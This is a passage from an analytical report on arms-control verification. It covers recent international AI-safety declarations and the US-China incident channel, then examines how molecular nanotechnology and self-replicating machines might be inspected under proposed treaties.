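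The appeal asks companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches agreed levels of ability. The signatories thus endorsed verification in principle but didn't commit to declaring data centers or admitting anyone to them.

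Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch, and a 21st country joined the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. The United States and China have the data centers that matter most to a training cap. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

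France joined a later initiative, signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November with five countries that had signed the September appeal: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not on the initial list. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, independent third-party evaluations and publication of non-sensitive results. This could be the first phase of an agency like Belfield's. But evaluators test the models a company gives them, so they would not discover a training run the company had hidden.

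Separately, after a summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that both leaders adopted the name, but the Chinese government's English statement still uses "AI" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions a limit on training.

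On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. The next exchange was due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported on 17 November that the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. As of early December, no published account confirms that the exchange took place.

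The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own problems, so it can't expose a violation that a government wants to hide. It could help inspectors later, because a staffed channel would give the two countries a place to send requests for clarification, which Baker and colleagues list as the first response to an ambiguous finding. Neither country has publicly agreed to let the other's inspectors into a data center.

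## Studies of inspection for nanotechnology

As of December 2026, nobody has built a molecular factory, so inspectors would instead find laboratories where researchers move small numbers of atoms, often with a scanning tunneling microscope. This instrument holds a sharp needle so close to a surface that a tiny electric current crosses the gap. The current reveals individual atoms, and the needle can also push them around. *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (Howard, 2002) reports that two IBM researchers used such a microscope in 1990 to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials.

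### What exists to inspect

The work closest to molecular manufacturing comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers press molecules together at chosen spots so that the mechanical force makes the chemical bond. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) start with two pieces of silicon facing each other at −269 °C. One carries scattered tall molecules, each holding up a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The other is coated with hydrogen and serves as the building site. A scanning tunneling microscope removes two hydrogen atoms from the site to make a reactive spot, and strips the iodine from one of the molecules. It then brings that molecule to the spot, going 50 trillionths of a meter deeper on each attempt, until the carbon pair bonds to the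 silicon and stays there when the molecule pulls away.

The team placed 18 carbon atoms, in nine pairs, to form an X, and built chains of four carbon atoms. The simplest step worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent) and the least reliable in 27 of 32 (84 percent). At 93 percent, nine placements in a row would succeed about half the time, and 100 in a row about once in 1,400 tries. Larger structures would need much more reliable steps or a way to repair mistakes.

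*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same company has made some progress on both. On bare silicon, the original molecule deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The chemists then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon and shortened the molecule's legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, though its true failure rate could still be almost 2 percent. The team could also pick up stray atoms, a first form of error correction. Its longest sequences removed about ten atoms.

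Other laboratories have automated the work or handled more atoms, but without building up bonded structures in this way. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, AI software arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb in 25 hours with about 900 moves, although a person still had to repair the needle occasionally, AZoNano reports in *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes how the software slid the carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface. MIT researchers have arranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal according to a plan, the Israeli news site ynet reports in *Scientists Have Come Closer to Arranging Atoms at Will* (2026).

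None of these instruments can build any part of another instrument like itself, and none can build a weapon.

### Ordinary materials and small laboratories

Nuclear inspectors follow uranium and plutonium, and AI inspectors could follow chips, but a molecular factory would use carbon, hydrogen, silicon and other elements that are available everywhere. In a passage that Howard quotes, Drexler wrote that destroying life with self-copying machines would need "only a single speck made of ordinary elements". Molecular manufacturing would be close to the hardest case that the designers of the 1946 nuclear plan imagined, a bomb made from clay.

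The laboratories are also hard to identify. A few huge factories make the most advanced AI chips, but researchers working on atomic precision use microscopes that many universities own. They can also build their own, as the inventors did in 1981. The same microscope, vacuum chamber and cooling system might be used to study superconductors one month and to make a molecular tool the next. The equipment fits in a room, so satellite images and electricity records would reveal very little.

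Kosal (2013) points out in *Anticipating the biological proliferation threat of nanotechnology* that nanotechnology as a whole is spread across universities, companies and government programs. Altmann (2005) reports in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* that more than 30 countries had plans for nanotechnology by 2001 and that governments spent about $3 billion on it in 2003. At an average of $1 million per laboratory, that would have funded about 3,000 laboratories, more than twice the number of locations the IAEA inspects. Nearly all would have been working on things like coatings, catalysts and electronics.

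Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, warned in 2017 that individuals or small groups could probably make nano-engineered weapons and surveillance devices, because the materials and knowledge are easy to get and production doesn't require a large plant. That may be true of some ordinary nanotechnology, but atomically precise building still takes a large team of specialists. The paper by Cowie and colleagues has more than 40 authors. That is far fewer people than build a frontier AI model, but inspectors could still interview members of such a team.

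The tool molecules are another possible point of control, since few chemists can make them. Inspectors could ask who had bought or made them, much as UN inspectors in Iraq asked about growth medium. But Blue and colleagues published a detailed recipe for their improved version, so a competent state program would not need a supplier.

### One copy every 1,000 seconds

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", molecular machines that would follow a program to bond atoms into almost any stable structure. A "replicator" would be a set of these machines that could copy itself. Drexler estimated that a replicator's arms, tape reader, computer and other parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then rounded up to a billion to be conservative. If the replicator placed a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. *Kinematic Self-Replicating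 Machines* reprints the calculation.

If every copy immediately starts making another, the number of replicators after *t* seconds is:

N = 2^(t/1000)

At one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single replicator would become 68.7 billion in ten hours. COMPUTE! (1987), a magazine for home computer owners, repeated this figure. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a replicator that Drexler sketched for a Stanford course in 1988 would be about the size and weight of a very small bacterium. The table uses this replicator's weight.

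| Time since the first replicator | Number | Total mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams |
| 10 hours | 69 billion | 1 milligram |
| 15.6 hours | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.2 kilograms |
| 18.3 hours | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 tonnes |

IAEA inspectors can tolerate small discrepancies because a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium. Nanotechnology inspectors could not ignore even one replicator, because it could multiply into a tonne in less than a day. That is also shorter than the 24 hours' notice the IAEA normally gives before visiting an undeclared place.

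Slower copying would delay the growth without changing its pattern. If each copy took a week instead of 1,000 seconds, an inspector who came in week 14 would have less than a billionth of a gram to find. At the next annual visit, in week 66, there would be more than a tonne, most of it made in the previous month.

Growth like this can't go on for long. COMPUTE! added that after a couple of days the replicators would outweigh the solar system. Before then, they would run out of suitable chemicals or energy, or overheat. Those limits might give inspectors something to measure. Suppose, for illustration, that building a kilogram of replicators took one kilowatt-hour. Doubling a kilogram in 1,000 seconds would then take 3.6 kilowatts, about as much as a powerful kettle, and doubling a tonne would take 3.6 megawatts, as much as a data center with 3,600 AI chips. A power meter would therefore give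 a clear warning only in the last few hours.

### Doubts that such machines will ever work

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". His main objections were that a machine controlling every atom in a reaction would need more fingers than could fit, since the fingers would also be made of atoms, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers instead of coming off at the right moment. Another chemist, George Whitesides, argued that self-replicating machines of this size would look much like living cells, and that other kinds would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

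Drexler and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already assemble molecules by following instructions. Altmann thought a later exchange between Drexler and Smalley hadn't clarified much, and he knew of no refereed paper that criticized the basic idea. He concluded that arms controllers should treat it as possible. The lack of a refereed refutation is weak evidence that the idea works, since scientists seldom write papers against proposals they consider fanciful.

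The Ottawa experiments are better evidence. A molecular tool released its carbon at the chosen place more than 90% of the time, which answers, for at least one reaction, Smalley's worry that atoms would stick to the tool. But each tool works only once, the team has to keep it near absolute zero, and a microscope vastly larger than the tool has to aim it. A replicator would have to aim and reload its own tools and make many other kinds of bond.

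It would also have to be much faster. The Oak Ridge system placed 74 atoms in 25 hours, counting both atoms in each molecule. At that rate, a machine with a billion atoms would take about 38,000 years to assemble. Drexler assumed a speed more than a billion times higher. It is hard to judge how soon anyone might close that gap, particularly now that AI can run some of the experiments.

If Smalley was right that replicators are impossible, an inspection regime for them would cost money and expose secrets needlessly. If Whitesides was right that replicators would resemble cells, inspectors would face much the same problem as with biological weapons, and a treaty on nanotechnology might add little to a stronger treaty on biology.

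### Joy's relinquishment and Howard's two treaties

Because no molecular manufacturing factory exists to measure, each proposal for inspecting the technology borrows its rules from a treaty about something else. The choice of treaty determines much of the resulting inspection rules, because it involves an assumption about how big, rare or recognizable the dangerous thing will be.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used biological weapons as his precedent. In an April 2000 *Wired* essay, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could give small groups the power of mass destruction, because they depend on knowledge more than on rare materials or large plants. Drexler had suggested a defensive "shield" of nanomachines that would work like an immune system, but Joy thought it might attack the living world it was meant to protect. The remaining option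 was "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy accepted that other countries would need proof, so he wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale. He expected it to conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it. To check that nobody was pursuing forbidden knowledge, inspectors would have to read laboratory notebooks and question researchers at any university or company that might be pursuing it. Joy's model was also weaker than it looked, because the Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors.

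In 2002, Sean Howard, who edited the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, wrote two sketches of an "Inner Space Treaty", one to regulate nanotechnology and one to abolish it. He offered both only to start a discussion.

The first adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in places changing only a few words. It allows peaceful nanotechnology and bans nanotechnological weapons. States would have to authorize and supervise the work of their companies and universities. They would also tell the UN and the public the location and results of the work, as far as this was "feasible and practicable". All facilities, equipment and devices would be open to representatives of other member states, on a reciprocal basis and after "reasonable advance notice".

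In principle, this access is very broad, since it makes no exception for companies or military laboratories. But the proposal sets no deadline for admitting visitors, creates no inspectorate, and does not specify what happens if a state refuses. The original clause covers bases on the Moon. Nobody has built one, so the clause has never been seriously tested, and any base would be hard for a visitor to overlook. Howard acknowledges that nanotechnology has far more facilities, and suggests borrowing some provisions from the chemical and biological treaties.

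The second sketch bans all nanotechnological engineering. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would run a global verification system, and member states would add what their own satellites and intelligence agencies found. Members would have to report any suspected research immediately. The organization could carry out challenge inspections at former nanotechnology laboratories and at sites that no other body monitored. A state could complain about an unnecessary or malicious inspection request, but Howard doesn't say whether the inspection would wait while the organization considered the complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, sets a strict deadline for blocking an inspection. The sketch leaves the technical details to an annex that Howard did not write.

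Complete bans are normally easier to verify than limits, but a complete ban on nanotechnology as Howard defines it would be an exception. That definition includes any work at scales under 100 nanometers, and modern computer chips have features much smaller than that. The chip industry would have to close before inspectors could treat a trace of nanotechnology as suspicious. A ban limited to machines that copy themselves would avoid this problem, but inspectors would then have to recognize such a machine, or a project to build one.

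Howard acknowledged several unsolved problems, including how inspectors could learn the intention behind research, who would draw the line between defensive and offensive work, and how companies could keep their secrets. He also thought inspections would be hard to time, because nobody knows what inspectors should look for before the technology takes shape, and once it has, the industry may be too large to control.

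### Treating nanoweapons as chemicals

The Foresight Institute's *Nanoweapons = chemical weapons?* quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who called the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention the most elaborate and intrusive in the history of arms control. The institute, which Drexler co-founded to promote molecular nanotechnology, asked whether classifying nanotechnology weapons as large chemicals might be easier than writing a new treaty.

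The idea has practical advantages. Almost every country has joined the convention, its inspectors have decades of experience inspecting a private industry, and countries outside it lose access to parts of the chemical trade. A challenge inspection can take place at any site, so a violator couldn't avoid inspection by using a small or undeclared laboratory.

Gubrud was too confident, though, in seeing little reason to think a member could make or store a militarily meaningful amount of chemical weapons without detection. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even over Syria. Routine inspections also depend on quantity. A plant doesn't have to declare the least restricted group of listed chemicals unless it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. That threshold makes sense for industrial chemicals, but a few grams of replicators might matter more than 30 tonnes of any listed chemical.

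The convention's wording leaves another gap, because it defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes" and a tiny machine might instead cut or heat a cell. Altmann proposed that members formally agree to count any harmful action by an agent smaller than a cell as chemical. He also proposed that members of the Biological Weapons Convention confirm that it covers artificial devices, and hybrids of living and artificial parts, that can enter the body. These clarifications seem worth making even if replicators prove impossible, because they would also cover simpler particles designed to injure cells.

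Altmann expected the convention's existing methods, including declarations, seals and samples, to be sufficient for the new agents. Sampling might be harder than he expected. Inspectors identify chemicals by comparing them with a library of known substances, which would not include a new machine, and a test for its elements might find only carbon and hydrogen. Inspectors would need to examine its structure under a powerful microscope. Taking samples could also be dangerous. Drug companies feared that an inspector could take away a living strain on a swab, and a swab that picked up one working replicator would hold a complete weapon that could make more of itself.

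### Altmann's limits on visible products

Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, did not find the Inner Space Treaty idea very convincing. His own study, published by a German foundation for peace research, set molecular manufacturing aside and looked at military products that ordinary nanotechnology might make possible within a decade or two. He wanted rules that inspectors could check mainly by eye.

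| Product | Proposed limit | How inspectors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained sensors | None smaller than 3–5 cm | Close visual inspection of military sites, research institutes and companies |
| Mobile robots, including altered animals | None smaller than 20–50 cm, with a few exceptions such as surgery | Visits to military sites, industry, police agencies and biology laboratories, with portable microscopes |
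| Missiles | None smaller than 20–50 cm, except fireworks and rescue lines | Visual inspection of military sites and factories |
| Guns and ammunition without metal | Complete ban | Visual inspection, lists of weapon types and a mark on each gun |
| Reusable armed vehicles without a crew | Complete ban | Observation from a few meters away, helped by satellites |

The limits are based on a device's size rather than how it works. An inspector can measure a small robot with a ruler, but it is hard to establish during a visit whether the robot contains nanotechnology, who controls it or whether it carries a weapon. For the same reason, Altmann advised against limits on miniature guidance systems, which sit inside a weapon, and preferred to limit the whole weapon. The disadvantage is that a size limit also covers harmless objects. Altmann had to make exceptions for inspecting pipes, searching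 damaged buildings and exploring other planets, and to prohibit toy robots below about 20 cm.

He also considered requiring a human to make every decision to fire, as a fallback if governments refused to ban armed robots. He judged this rule practically impossible to verify in advance, because the owner could change the software after the inspectors left, and examining the software would be far too intrusive. Inspectors of AI face the same difficulty when they try to learn what a data center's chips are computing.

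Some limits would be harder to check. Altmann proposed a ten-year moratorium on implants and other changes to the body that have no medical purpose. To verify it, challenge inspectors might need to see surgical records and interview patients.

Part of the plan is now out of date. Altmann set the size limit for mobile robots below one meter so that armed forces would not have to give up equipment they already had. Small drones have since become common as consumer products and weapons, so governments would now have to confiscate huge numbers of legal devices, whereas a preventive limit is much easier to adopt before the product exists.

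The method would also fail if machines became too small to see. Altmann wrote that visual checks would largely be enough as long as robots under about a millimeter were impractical. Portable microscopes would help a little below that size, but inspectors could not search a military base for bacterium-sized machines.

Altmann's conclusions about the long term were more radical. He argued that preventing the misuse of nanotechnology and related technologies would require "very intense inspection rights" and international criminal law. People already let their own governments inspect workplaces, audit accounts and search for evidence of crimes, and he thought states would need to let international bodies inspect them to a similar degree. Armed forces would resist because secrecy is essential to preparing for war. He inferred that national armed forces might eventually be unable to guarantee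 security, and that states should gradually move toward an international monopoly on legitimate force.

The reasoning is consistent, but it shows how much inspection would demand of states more clearly than how to get them to agree to it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors who could find microscopic weapons would learn far more about a country's defenses than any rival government has been allowed to. States would probably agree only if they already trusted one another a great deal, in which case they would have less need for inspectors.

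In the near term, Altmann recommended openness about military research, and export controls where treaties took too long. He also thought restraint by the United States could gain time, because the country was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as all others combined. That figure is over 20 years old, so an agreement today could not rely on one country's restraint.

### Built-in controls and a single program

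The Foresight Institute favored making the machines themselves safer. In guidelines first published around 2000, it asked developers to design replicators that can't copy themselves in a natural environment. A replicator might depend on an ingredient that doesn't exist in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. It could also stop working on a set date and keep a record of what it had made. Later designs for molecular manufacturing moved further toward factories that were fixed in one place and couldn't gather their own materials.

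Inspectors of such machines would mostly examine designs and records. They could test the safeguards on a sample of machines and compare each factory's records with its supplies. Companies might accept this more readily than open-ended searches of their laboratories. The artificial ingredient might also be scarce enough for inspectors to track, as they track uranium, but the quantities could be tiny. If the ingredient made up a millionth of a replicator's weight, one gram would be enough for a tonne of replicators.

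The guidelines are voluntary, and Altmann found Drexler's and the institute's arguments about arms control short and superficial. Built-in controls help prevent accidents and misuse by customers who buy a finished factory. They do much less to stop a government that designs its own machines, because it can leave the controls out. Security features in AI chips have the same limit, since they restrain only people who use those chips.

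Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in the United States, argued from 2003 for a single international program that would develop molecular factories before anyone else, then distribute versions with built-in restrictions. As with the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, its staff would know the technology well enough to recognize misuse, and any factory outside the program would be a violation.

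A nanotechnology program would have no equivalent of the Authority's uranium mines, so it would need another way to detect unauthorized work in ordinary laboratories. It would also be hard to secure, because an employee could walk out with a copy of the design or a machine too small for a guard to see. Governments would have to give up their own programs before knowing whether molecular manufacturing works, and agree on who would control a factory that could make almost anything. They might agree more easily before any country has a clear lead, though they would also see less need for an agreement then.

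### Research, factories or weapons

The proposals call for inspections at three different stages. Joy and Howard's abolition treaty would start with research, built-in controls apply to production equipment, and Altmann's size limits apply mainly to products.

| Stage | What inspectors would look for | Access they would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Forbidden experiments, special tool molecules, unexplained projects | Laboratories, notebooks and staff in dozens of countries | The same experiments serve harmless purposes |
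| Production equipment | Working factories, their supplies and their instructions | Factories, designs and production records | A hidden factory might be small and able to copy itself |
| Finished weapons | Objects of a forbidden kind or size | Military bases, companies and test sites | A fast factory could make them after the visit |

Inspecting finished weapons exposes the fewest secrets, and it works when production is slow. An army that needed two years to build a forbidden stock of robots would probably have some in storage during an annual visit. If a factory could make a tonne of them overnight, an empty warehouse would be almost no evidence of compliance, so the agreement would have to cover the factory.

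Inspecting research gives the earliest warning but covers the most people and the largest amount of harmless work. It would also be a poor use of inspectors now, when the best laboratories are placing carbon atoms a few at a time. Much of this work is public. The Ottawa company has published its methods, success rates and failures, which show more about the state of the technology than a short visit would. A secret government program would publish nothing, but to find it, inspectors would first have to know which of thousands of laboratories to visit.

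Production equipment looks like the best target for inspection if molecular factories ever become possible. A factory would be more distinctive than a research microscope, and inspections could begin before any weapons existed. Proposals for tracking AI chips start at the factory for similar reasons, but nobody knows whether a molecular factory would be as large as a chip plant or small enough to fit on a desk. If a molecular factory could make more factories, inspectors would have the best chance of keeping track of them while there was only one.

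States could prepare for that moment without admitting inspectors to every nanotechnology laboratory today. They could declare government programs in atomically precise building, exchange scientific visits, and agree in advance on which results would trigger closer inspection. These might include a machine that reloads its own tools or one that makes a working part for another machine. Independent scientists could confirm published results by repeating the experiments. The agreement would again depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to uncover secret results.
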